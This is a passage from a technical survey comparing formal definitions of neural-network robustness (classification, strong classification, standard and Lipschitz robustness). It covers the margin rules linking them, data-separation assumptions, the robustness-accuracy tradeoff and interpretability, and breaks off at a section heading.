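
Neither SR nor CR implies the other, as an image classified with 51% confidence shows. If a perturbation lowers that confidence to 49%, the predicted class changes but the output barely does, so SR can hold while CR fails. If a perturbation raises it to 91%, the class stays the same but the output changes a lot, so CR can hold while SR fails.

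Casadio and colleagues conclude that CR gives the wrong result in both cases. They consider a tiny change in an uncertain prediction acceptable, but see a jump to 91% caused by a little noise as a fault. Whether they are right depends on how the output is used. If a doctor or another program relies on the probability, the jump is misleading. If a machine sorts letters by the predicted digit alone, the jump is harmless, but the fall to 49% sends a letter to the wrong place.

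On confident images, SR implies CR but CR does not imply SR, so their further claim that the definitions agree on these images is true in only one direction. If the true class starts above 0.5 + δ, SR keeps it above 0.5, so CR holds. But the fall from 85% to 60% satisfies CR and violates SR, even though 85% is a confident prediction.

When the outputs are probabilities, SCR implies a form of SR, so the same analysis does not hold for every pairing of the definitions, contrary to what Casadio and colleagues suggest. If the true class's probability stays above η, it changes by less than 1 − η. The other classes share less than 1 − η between them, so each of their probabilities also changes by less than that. For example, SCR with η = 0.95 implies SR with δ = 0.05. At η = 0.52 the implied δ is 0.48, which is a loose bound. The jump from 51% to 91% is not a counterexample, because 51% is already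 below the threshold. By the same reasoning, CR with m classes implies SR with δ = 1 − 1/m, which is 0.9 for ten classes and therefore a very weak constraint.

SR alone does not imply SCR, however small δ is. A network that gives the same output for every input satisfies SR with δ = 0, even where that output is wrong. To derive SCR from SR, the engineer also has to know that the network's score for the true class is above η + δ on the unperturbed input.

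### The margin rule

SR implies CR if the margin at the centre of the ball exceeds 2δ, where δ is the most that SR allows any score to change. In the worst case, the highest score falls by δ and the second-highest rises by δ. This reduces the gap between them by 2δ but leaves it positive, so the predicted class cannot change. *FragileFlow* (2026), which studies correct predictions with too little margin to survive a perturbation, gives the full proof in a few lines.

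Suppose that a network gives an image scores of 4.0 for "7", 2.5 for "9" and 0.3 for "1", and that each score can change by at most δ. The margin between the top two scores is 1.5, so the predicted class cannot change if δ is below 0.75. With δ = 0.7, the worst case is 3.3 for "7" and 3.2 for "9". With δ = 0.8, the scores could become 3.2 and 3.3, which would change the prediction to "9".

The rule also explains the two 7s. For the 7 classified at 51% against 49%, the margin is 0.02, so SR protects the class only if δ is below 0.01. The fall to 49% is a change of 0.02, which exceeds that limit. For the 7 classified at 85% against 15%, the margin is 0.70, so δ must be below 0.35. The fall to 45% is a change of 0.40, which is also over the limit.

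If the network classifies x̂ correctly with a margin above 2δ, SR(ε, δ) implies CR(ε). LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, εL), so it also implies CR(ε) if that margin is above 2εL. With the δ of 10 that Casadio and colleagues chose, SR implies CR only for images with a margin above 20.

The factor of 2 comes from measuring the output by its largest single change. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, give the constant for every ℓp norm, in the form of a certified radius. In terms of δ, their result requires

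margin > 2^(1 − 1/p) · δ

which is 2δ for ℓ∞, √2·δ for ℓ2 and δ for ℓ1. In the example with a margin of 1.5, a change of 0.8 could flip the class under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2, where √2 × 0.8 is only 1.13. An ℓ2 change of 0.8 cannot lower one score by 0.8 and also raise another by 0.8.

The margin rule refers only to the scores, so it applies whatever made them change. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) uses it for text classifiers that can give the same text different labels depending on the context in which a system serves them. For probabilities, the paper measures the change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. The label cannot change if the margin is above twice that distance, which is equivalent to the ℓ1 rule. Every label change in the paper's data had a margin within this limit, but the proof already guarantees that result, so it is not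 evidence for the rule. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points out that a check of the ℓ2 version cannot fail for the same reason.

### Which answer counts as right?

The margin rule shows that a prediction stays the same, and it takes a correct prediction at x̂ to turn that into CR. Definitions of robustness differ in which answer they compare the prediction with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort them into three types. Write h(x) for the class the network predicts, c(x) for the true class, and x′ for a perturbed version of x. An attack succeeds under each type if:

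- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the network no longer gives its original answer.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the network's answer differs from the true class of the original input.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the network is wrong about the perturbed input itself.

CR is of the corrupted-instance type because it compares every prediction in the ball with the original image's label y. SCR uses the same label but sets a threshold for that label's score. Brau and colleagues' definition is of the prediction-change type because it requires only that the class stay the same. SR and LR also use the network's original output as their reference, but they fit that type only loosely because they compare scores instead of classes. None of CR, SCR, SR and LR is of the error-region type.

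If the network classifies the original input correctly, h(x) equals c(x), so the first two types are the same. CR therefore holds exactly when the prediction at x̂ is correct and does not change within the ball. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that meet both conditions.

The corrupted-instance and error-region types coincide if the true class is the same throughout the ball. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, say that all three types coincide in natural settings such as image classification. If the true class changes inside the ball, a perfect classifier's answer changes with it, which is a failure under the other two types but not under the error-region type. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) prefers the error-region type for this reason, calling it "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance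 type "constant in the ball". *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the extreme case where the ball covers the whole input space. A classifier that gives every input the same class then has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while the true classification has the lowest error-region risk.

Diochnos and colleagues show how much the types can differ, using inputs of 100 random bits. An input's true class is "yes" if every bit in a certain set is 1, and "no" otherwise. A simple learning algorithm starts with a rule requiring all 100 bits to be 1, and drops a bit from the rule whenever a "yes" example has a 0 there. If the true rule involves 20 bits, only about one input in a million is a "yes". The 7,232 training examples almost never include one, so the learned rule still requires all 100 bits. This rule classifies practically every input as "no" and is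 almost always right.

An attacker has to turn about 50 zeros into ones to change that prediction. The attacker can make it wrong by changing only the ten or so zeros among the 20 bits that matter, because the true class then becomes "yes" while the rule still gives "no". The classifier is therefore about five times as robust under the first two types as under the third.

Diochnos and colleagues advocate the error-region type because it alone guarantees that a successful attack produces a misclassified input. But it is hard to measure because labels for the perturbed inputs are usually unavailable, as Wang and colleagues note in their work on random perturbations. The corrupted-instance type needs only the dataset's original label, so an engineer can measure it.

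### Implications and their conditions

In the table, the margin and the true-class score f_y(x̂) are computed at the centre of the ball, and m is the number of classes.

| If a network satisfies | it also satisfies | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| LR(ε, L) | SR(ε, δ) | εL ≤ δ |
| SR(ε, δ), with δ > 0 | LR(ε, L) | no general condition on δ and L |
| SCR(ε, η) | CR(ε) | scores are probabilities and η ≥ 0.5 |
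| CR(ε) | SCR(ε, η) | scores are probabilities and η ≤ 1/m |
| SCR(ε, η) | SR(ε, δ) | scores are probabilities and δ ≥ 1 − η |
| SR(ε, δ) | SCR(ε, η) | f_y(x̂) > η + δ |
| CR(ε) | SR(ε, δ) | scores are probabilities and δ ≥ 1 − 1/m |
| SR(ε, δ) | CR(ε) | x̂ is classified correctly with margin > 2δ |
| LR(ε, L) | CR(ε) | x̂ is classified correctly with margin > 2εL |

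## What does each definition assume about the data?

Classification robustness (CR) and strong classification robustness (SCR) both require the network to assign one class throughout the ε-ball. That is reasonable only if no true class boundary passes through the ball. Casadio and colleagues assume that the training points lie away from these boundaries. They consider this assumption usually valid because most datasets give each input a single label instead of a probability for each class. But a single label records only the annotator's choice, not how close the image was to another class.

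### When two balls overlap

Suppose a dataset contains an image labelled 3 and another labelled 5, and no pixel differs between them by more than 0.15. With ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞, the image halfway between them is within 0.075 of both, so it lies in both balls. CR around one image requires the network to classify the halfway image as a 3, and CR around the other requires a 5, so no network can satisfy both. If the scores are probabilities, SCR with η = 0.52 can't hold around both images either, because the halfway image would need two probabilities above 0.52, which add up to more than 1.

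A true boundary can also cross a ball where the dataset has no image on the far side. The requirements are then consistent, so a network can satisfy CR, but only by misclassifying part of the ball, an error that can't be detected from the training data.

Extending CR to every possible input would make the problem worse. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that the input space in most classification tasks is connected, so if labels were constant around every point, they would be constant everywhere. One could change a 3 into a 5 in steps smaller than ε, and each step would have to keep the same label.

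Standard robustness (SR) and Lipschitz robustness (LR) can't become contradictory in this way, since a network with a constant output satisfies both around every input. A network can also satisfy them and still classify close images correctly. In a two-class version of the example, the network could give "3" a probability of 0.6 at the first image, 0.5 wherever the balls overlap and 0.4 at the second image. It would classify both images correctly, though only with low confidence, and could satisfy SR with δ = 0.1.

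SR and LR assume that the right output varies slowly at the chosen scale, although Casadio and colleagues conclude that neither makes assumptions about how the training data are distributed. If two balls overlap, SR lets the outputs at their centres differ by at most 2δ. If one centre is an unmistakable 3 and the other an unmistakable 5, the right probabilities differ by almost 1, and SR with δ = 0.1 forbids them. LR has the same difficulty, since with L = 10 a probability needs a distance of at least 0.1 to fall from 1 to 0. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that two close training points of different classes force any classifier that fits both to have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

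### How far apart are the classes?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. Balls of radius ε around two images cannot overlap if the images are more than 2ε apart, so balls around training images of different classes do not overlap when ε is below half the smallest of these distances.

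| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two rows leave out a few images. SVHN had one image that appeared twice with different labels, so no classifier could get both copies right, and one that was mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of the ImageNet classes, had three duplicated pairs and two very noisy images. With these images removed, the balls don't overlap at the usual ε, though the gap on SVHN is small.

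Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust up to r. The proof resembles Leino and colleagues' argument for a global Lipschitz constant. It uses a classifier that scores each class by the input's distance to the nearest point of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. Each score changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, so a slowly varying function is enough to separate the classes.

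The proof depends on the distance to every point that a class could produce, whereas the measurements cover only the images in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if closer pairs exist, they are rare enough not to show up in the test sets, so a robust and accurate classifier should still be possible on those sets.

### Small changes that alter the true class

Even when the dataset's images are far apart, the true class can change within the ε-ball around one of them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each test image, their program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other classes, picked the closest result, and altered the test image towards it as far as ε allowed. They also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people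 labelled the results, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| ε under ℓ∞ | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At ε = 0.3, no two MNIST training images of different classes have overlapping balls, according to the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. CR's requirements are therefore consistent there, but they include the wrong answer for some of the images in those balls. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the way MNIST was prepared. Its digits are centred and straightened, so even unlimited data prepared this way might never include those images. A network can then learn shortcuts that are very stable but have little to do with the digit. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and it remains one under noise of 0.4 per pixel.

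Even a correct certificate doesn't protect against this, because it guarantees that the network keeps an image's original label, including where the alteration has made that label wrong. One network was proven to keep the original label on 87% of test images under any change within radius 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered within that radius, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

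A radius of 0.4 is large, and MNIST is the only one of these datasets on which networks had achieved robustness at such a radius. There is less evidence for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. This is about three times the usual 8/255, but just below the 27/255 at which the dataset's closest balls would begin to touch. So the distance between a dataset's images can overstate how far an image can be changed before its true class changes.

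### Are the violations that verifiers find real?

A robustness verifier reports any input in the ball around the original that the network classifies differently. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked how many of these counterexamples are real errors. Some MNIST digits could pass for either a 0 or a 6, and switching between those two classes on such a digit is hardly an error.

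Since no expert could inspect thousands of images, they used an ensemble of other classifiers instead, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label counted as acceptable for an image if about 30% of the ensemble chose it. A counterexample was a false positive if the network gave it an acceptable label. At ε = 0.03, 6.9% of the counterexamples for one MNIST network and 1.95% of those for one CIFAR-10 network were false positives. Pooled across all the networks and radii they tested, the rates were 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

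Afzal and colleagues checked the same two sets by eye and found that the ensemble, which served as the expert, had made some errors in both directions. Their corrected counts give 79 false positives out of 695 for MNIST, or 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. For CIFAR-10 the rate is 5.7%.

The MNIST figure is striking because ε was only 0.03 per pixel, a tenth of the smaller radius that Tramèr and colleagues used. A change that small can hardly turn a clear 0 into a 6, so the original images must already have been ambiguous, which Casadio and colleagues' assumption rules out. The 79 images are about 8% of those tested, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' labellers all agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. The two results may be compatible, since people who agree on the best label can still find a second one defensible.

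Afzal and colleagues suggest relaxing CR to allow any label that the ensemble accepts for the original image. The contradiction between two overlapping balls then disappears if their sets of allowed labels share a label. The relaxed property lowered the false-positive rate for the MNIST network to 3.2%.

### Why does robustness cost accuracy?

Training for robustness usually lowers clean accuracy, as raising β in TRADES did. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the data themselves, the definition of robust error or a shortage of training examples.

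Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can be inherent. They constructed a two-class problem, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is y·η plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 784 weak features and η = 3/√784 ≈ 0.107, a single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting y, but the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 2η, about 0.21, can move the mean of every weak feature from y·η to −y·η, which makes the sign of their average wrong 99.9% of the time.

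No classifier can avoid this tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like a clean input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels the second correctly must mislabel the first, which is 19 times as common (95% against 5%). A clean error rate of e therefore limits robust accuracy to at most 19e. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More data can't help, because the bound holds even when the distribution is known exactly.

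Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this problem overlap, whereas those in real image datasets are well separated. The theorem thus describes a case in which the assumption behind CR fails. But their measurement could not have detected that failure. The balls around two examples of opposite classes overlap only if the examples differ by at most 4η, about 0.43, in every feature. The chance of a difference that small is about 24% for one weak feature and below 1 in 10⁴⁸⁰ for all 784, so any sample of realistic size from this distribution would look perfectly separated. The distances in the table therefore don't rule out an inherent conflict or give evidence for one.

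For Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, the fault lies in what the usual robust error compares. It takes the true class probabilities at the centre, p(x̂), and compares them with the network's output q(x) at the worst point of the ball:

max over the ε-ball of KL( p(x̂) ‖ q(x) )

Suppose the true probability of class A is 0.6 at the centre and ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 across the ball. A network that outputs the true probability everywhere has an error of 0.105, while an oversmoothed network that outputs 0.6 throughout has an error of zero. Pang and colleagues define SCORE (self-consistent robust error) by replacing p(x̂) with p(x), the true probabilities at the perturbed input. Under SCORE, the first network has an error of zero and the second has an error of 0.092.

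In practice nobody knows p(x) away from the data. Pang and colleagues therefore prove bounds that link the two errors when a true distance, such as ℓ2, takes the place of KL:

|R − C| ≤ R_SCORE ≤ R + C

Here R is the usual robust error, and C is the largest change in the true probabilities within a ball around an input, averaged over inputs. Lowering R lowers the upper limit on SCORE, but once R falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower limit. In a one-dimensional example where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when R fell to roughly that value.

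The usual error penalises a perfect network wherever the true probabilities vary within a ball. How much of the lost accuracy this explains depends on C, which nobody can compute for real images. If each ball lies well inside one class, C is zero and the new definition gives the same error as the usual one. Pang and colleagues' explanation therefore requires ambiguity between classes, which Yang and colleagues found no sign of in the benchmarks.

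### A shortage of data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that robustness can be out of reach even when the classes are far apart and a perfect robust classifier exists. Their construction works as follows:

1. Each input has d − 1 large features, each +1 or −1 at random, so there are 2^(d−1) combinations.
2. A fixed table, filled in at random, assigns each combination to one of two classes.
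3. One more feature has a tiny value whose sign gives the class.

An accurate classifier can read the sign of the tiny feature. A robust classifier also exists, which rounds the large features to +1 or −1 and looks up the class in the table. But an attacker can set the tiny feature to zero, and a learner can then only guess the class of any combination it has not seen in training. For n training examples, Prach and Lampert choose d so that the examples cover at most about 1.6% of the combinations. Every learning method then has a robust accuracy below 51%, on average over all possible tables. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 23 features are enough for this result.

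Unlike the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, this one fully satisfies the assumption behind CR, and enough data would solve it, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorem also relies on a random table, in which no entry helps to predict another, and photographs are surely more regular. It proves that separated classes do not guarantee that a network can learn to be robust, but it doesn't prove that this happens with images.

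Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz-bounded networks on CIFAR-10 and found that each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points to certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Training longer on the same images helped much less. The networks were flexible enough to fit the training images robustly with almost no error, and they failed only on new images.

Prach and Lampert also looked for a counterpart to the tiny feature in CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which sorts the directions in a dataset by how much the images vary along them. When they removed the 512 strongest of the 3,072 directions, only 2% of the variation remained, yet an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly. With only the 16 strongest directions, which hold 72% of the variation, accuracy was 43%. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint detail that generalises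 well but that a small perturbation can overwrite. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' problem are similar, so this result fits both accounts.

They differ in the effect of adding data, and the evidence on this is mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it on the full datasets. Prach and Lampert found that robust accuracy keeps rising with more data, but they did not show that the loss of clean accuracy disappears. The same architecture still reached either high clean accuracy or high certified accuracy, depending on the loss. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that, in a linear setting, robust training with additional unlabelled data can remove the tradeoff.

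Prach and Lampert regard human vision as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore the brittle features that networks use. For CIFAR-10 at the usual small radii, a shortage of data has the most direct support as an explanation for low robust accuracy. It is still unknown whether more data would also restore all the lost clean accuracy.

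### Does the distance match what people see?

All four definitions assume that the chosen distance agrees with what people regard as a small change. For images, no ℓp norm does so reliably. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same ℓ2 distance as adding faint random noise to the whole picture. A network that ignores every change of that size misses the pineapple, while one that reacts to all of them also reacts to the noise. They also prove that finding a distance that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone with such a distance could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

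Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measured the mismatch on ImageNet. For safe changes, they applied 30 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, at five strengths each. For unsafe changes, they took the difference between two images of different classes, which turns one image into the other when added to it. Many safe changes were as large under ℓ∞ as the unsafe ones, so any ε small enough to exclude the unsafe changes also excluded many safe ones.

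Their alternative, projected displacement (PD), takes the direction of a change into account. For an image x̂ and a change z, it is

PD(x̂, z) = max over x̃ of max(0, z·u) / (½‖x̃ − x̂‖₂)

where x̃ runs over up to 50 training images from each other class, and u is the direction from x̂ to x̃, scaled to length 1. PD reaches 1 when the change covers half the distance to an image of another class. If that image is 10 units away, a change of length 6 straight towards it has a PD of 1.2, while an equally long change at right angles to every such direction has a PD of 0. Random noise is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction in a high-dimensional space, so even strong noise counts as small.

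On average over the test images, a single PD threshold admitted most of the corruptions and excluded the unsafe changes. DreamSim, a neural network tuned to human judgements of similarity, also did this, but attackers can fool a learned distance as they can fool a classifier. The unsafe changes were easy to exclude, however, because each replaced the whole picture. Turning a 3 into a 5 with a few strokes, as Tramèr and colleagues did, would be a harder test.

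Muthukumar and colleagues also prove that, in an exact version of PD, robustness up to a threshold of 1 never conflicts with the true labels. But the exact version requires knowing where the true classes end, which is what the classifier is meant to learn. The practical version uses only the training images.

CR, SCR and SR can adopt PD by replacing the ε-ball with the set of changes whose PD is at most ε. LR also uses the distance on the right-hand side of its inequality. PD is zero for any change that doesn't lead towards another class, so LR would then require the output to stay the same under such a change, however large it was.

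## How easy is each definition to understand and to set?

An engineer who adopts a definition of robustness has to choose its numbers and explain them to other people. This is easiest with classification robustness (CR). In Vehicle's tutorial, the engineer describes a valid image, specifies that the network's chosen label is the one with the highest score, and supplies ε when running the program. The example uses ε = 0.005, slightly more than one step on a 255-step brightness scale.

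The other definitions each need one more number. The table gives example settings for a digit classifier that outputs probabilities, with ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞, so no pixel changes by more than a tenth of the range from black to white. The last column gives Casadio and colleagues' interpretability ratings.

| Definition | Extra number | What it means to a user | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR | none | the digit is still read correctly | high |
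| SCR | η = 0.52 | the right digit keeps a probability above 52% | medium |
| SR | δ = 0.1 | no probability moves by more than 10 percentage points | medium |
| LR | L = 2 | for each 1% of pixel change, no probability moves by more than 2 points | low |

Casadio and colleagues prefer Lipschitz robustness (LR) for other reasons but consider it the hardest to interpret. They argue that pixel distance and output distance each make sense separately, but that the Lipschitz constant L requires a relationship between the two, which most domains lack. For example, they ask what it would mean for the output probabilities to move at most twice as far as the image. The ratings are their own judgement, which they did not test on users.

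As the table shows, L = 2 can be explained in words if the norm is ℓ∞ and the outputs are probabilities. L is harder to set than to understand, because nothing about handwriting suggests that it should be 2 rather than 1 or 5. By contrast, an engineer can choose ε by looking at altered digits, and η or δ by asking how much confidence the user needs.

η and δ are also hard to interpret when they apply to raw scores. If a network's raw scores feed a softmax, raising one of them by 10 multiplies that class's odds against any other by about 22,000, so it is hard to say whether δ = 10 is strict. The medium ratings therefore make sense only when the outputs are probabilities. L has the same problem, but the user of a Lipschitz-bounded network never has to interpret L, because the certificate is a distance between images.

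### A drone steered in metres and radians

L should be easier to set in control problems, where inputs and outputs often have physical units. Suppose a car's cruise control brakes according to the measured distance to the car ahead, and L is 0.1 m/s² per metre. A sensor error of half a metre then changes the braking by at most 0.05 m/s². An engineer can choose L from the sensor's accuracy and the jolt passengers will tolerate. The same L covers errors of every size, whereas standard robustness (SR) would need a separate δ for each.

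The gliding drone that Kessler and colleagues studied is a harder case. Its controller takes six measurements and steers by moving the drone's centre of mass. It outputs the displacement as a fraction of the drone's length, ranging from 0.181 to 0.193. Flinkow and colleagues trained a controller for the same drone to satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with L = 0.3. They limited the height to within 2 metres of the target path and let the other five measurements vary over their full ranges, instead of using an ε-ball.

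They give L no unit, and they measure input distance with the ℓ2 norm. On the raw measurements, this norm would add squared metres to squared radians and count an error of one metre the same as an error of 57 degrees. L = 0.3 probably does not refer to raw measurements, though. Random states in the band are typically metres apart, so the limit would allow changes far larger than the output's whole range of 0.012, yet an ordinary controller broke it on 42% of random samples. Kessler and colleagues rescaled the measurements to run from 0 to 1. If Flinkow and colleagues did the same with both inputs and output, L = 0.3 converts to these limits when one input changes alone:

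| Input | Range | Largest change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.97 to 3.49 m/s | 0.0014 per m/s |
| Pitch angle | −0.97 to −0.07 rad | 0.0040 per rad |
| Horizontal position | 0.48 to 41.71 m | 0.00009 per m |

An engineer can assess these figures. For instance, an error of one metre in horizontal position may change the output by at most 0.7% of its range. But the limits depend on the range of the training data. If the simulated flights had covered twice the distance, the same L would have allowed half as much change per metre. Choosing a separate limit for each input would avoid this, but the engineer would then have to set six numbers instead of the one that LR needs.

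Rescaling affects ε as well. With ε = 0.01, the ball covers 0.41 metres of horizontal position but only half a degree of pitch.

Kessler and colleagues tried values of L from 0.00001 to 0.01 and recorded how often the controller passed, rather than deriving L from the drone's physics. Some of their other properties used a distance in metres from the target path, so they could judge those results directly. Their controllers met two of these properties only at distances of 27 metres or more, which the researchers called useless in practice.

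Units also help catch mistakes, such as the limit of L/ε that Kessler and colleagues used instead of εL. If L is in output per metre and ε is in metres, εL is in units of output, while L/ε is in output per square metre. Rescaling had removed the units that would have revealed the error.

The objection to L is therefore strong for images but much weaker for control. In control, L can be the most natural parameter if the engineer keeps the units and does not combine different kinds of input into one distance.

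### Outputs without classes

The drone's controller outputs a number, not a class, so CR and strong classification robustness (SCR) do not apply to it. An engineer could divide the output into "pitch up" below 0.187 and "pitch down" above it, but then 0.1869 and 0.1871 would count as different answers even though they are almost the same command. SR and LR need only a way to measure the distance between outputs, so they suit both classification and regression (predicting numbers).

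A definition can also state which outputs are acceptable. One of Kessler and colleagues' properties requires an output of at least 0.187 whenever the drone is more than a given distance above its path. Like CR, and unlike SR and LR, such a definition specifies the right answer.

Flinkow and colleagues discuss a similar case, the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which chooses among five advisories. When another aircraft is dangerously close, the system must not advise "clear of conflict", but it may advise any of the turns. Another requirement applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the system's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. These conditions limit each sensor reading separately, so they define a region called a hyper-rectangle. The ε-ball under ℓ∞ is a hyper-rectangle whose limits lie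 ε on either side of a known input. An engineer has to choose more numbers for a general hyper-rectangle than for an ε-ball, but each number has a unit and is chosen for a reason.

### Balls with no other sentences

For text, even ε is hard to interpret. Language systems convert a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the classifier takes as input. A slightly altered image is still an image, but most points near a sentence's embedding don't correspond to any sentence. CR can therefore hold throughout an ε-ball that contains no sentence's embedding except the original's.

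Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They found a tradeoff in the size of the balls. Smaller balls were easier to verify but contained fewer unseen sentences. Their example is a chatbot that must admit to being a machine whenever someone asks. They build a region for such a question as follows:

1. Generate variants of the question, such as "Are you a robot?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?", by changing characters, words or the whole sentence.
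2. Compute the embedding of each variant.
3. Enclose the embeddings in a hyper-rectangle, and rotate it to fit them more closely.

Rotation can greatly shrink the region. If three embeddings lie at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), the smallest upright rectangle around them has an area of 1, while a rotated one can have an area of zero. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points, would fit better but takes too much computation in many dimensions. In the experiments, regions built from variants were easier to verify than ε-balls and also contained more unseen sentences. Both the size and the shape of the regions contributed to this gain.

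A region can still include the wrong sentences. When the researchers used a language model to rephrase a question about whether the chatbot was human, one result was a question about whether it enjoyed conversation. If the embedding of that sentence falls inside the region, CR requires the classifier to label it as a question about identity. An engineer cannot easily check for such errors, because there is no way to invert the embedding and list the sentences in a region. CR's high rating for readability therefore does not apply to text.

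### Is the trained network easier to explain?

Interpretability can also mean how easily people can explain a trained network's outputs, which does not depend on how readable the definition is. The 784-pixel linear classifier is easy to explain because its weights show exactly how each pixel affects the score, yet it violates CR at ε = 0.1. A network can also satisfy CR while its scores vary within the ball in ways that nobody can explain. A constraint limits a network's outputs without explaining them, although Casadio and colleagues present understandable constraints as a way to make networks more explainable.

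Most of the evidence on explanation concerns input gradients, the gradients of the loss or a score with respect to the pixels. When Tsipras and colleagues displayed these gradients as images for three datasets, those of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. They also ran PGD with a much larger ε than in training. The resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals for ordinary networks, but often resembled another class for adversarially trained ones.

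Tsipras and colleagues judged the images by eye and called the experiments exploratory. The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* likewise notes that claims of human alignment in robust vision networks rest mostly on visualisations.

An experiment by Tsipras and colleagues suggests one cause. They trained linear classifiers, whose weights determine the gradient, to tell 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with little relation to the class, whereas adversarial training gave those pixels none. This fits the gradient penalty described earlier, since weight on such a pixel adds more to the penalty than its small contribution to accuracy justifies.

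The effect also occurs outside adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse and found that training a network to have perceptually aligned gradients makes it more robust.

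*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a more general explanation. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training image. Its weight has no effect on the training predictions, so ordinary training can leave the weight at any value, but a penalty on slope shrinks it to zero without reducing accuracy. Robust training can likewise remove the network's response to changes that never occur in real images, but it must preserve some response to the changes that distinguish classes. The remaining gradient then resembles real image features.

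To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths. They compared the networks' gradients with those of an image generator, using a similarity measure that agrees well with human perception. With all three methods, similarity rose with training strength, peaked, and then fell. The strongest training also suppressed the response to real image features, and accuracy dropped sharply.

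In another test, Srinivas and colleagues added an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST images. They compared each network's sensitivity to noise on the letter with its sensitivity to noise on the digit, and this ratio was much lower for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must have this effect. The image generator is also only a stand-in for an ideal classifier.

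The benefit may be limited to gradient-based explanations. Nourelahi (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared 12 ImageNet networks using nine methods that estimate how much each part of an image matters. Adversarially trained networks scored higher with gradient-based methods, but not with methods that perturb the image or use class activation maps, which locate important regions from the network's internal responses.

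### Lipschitz-bounded networks and human attention

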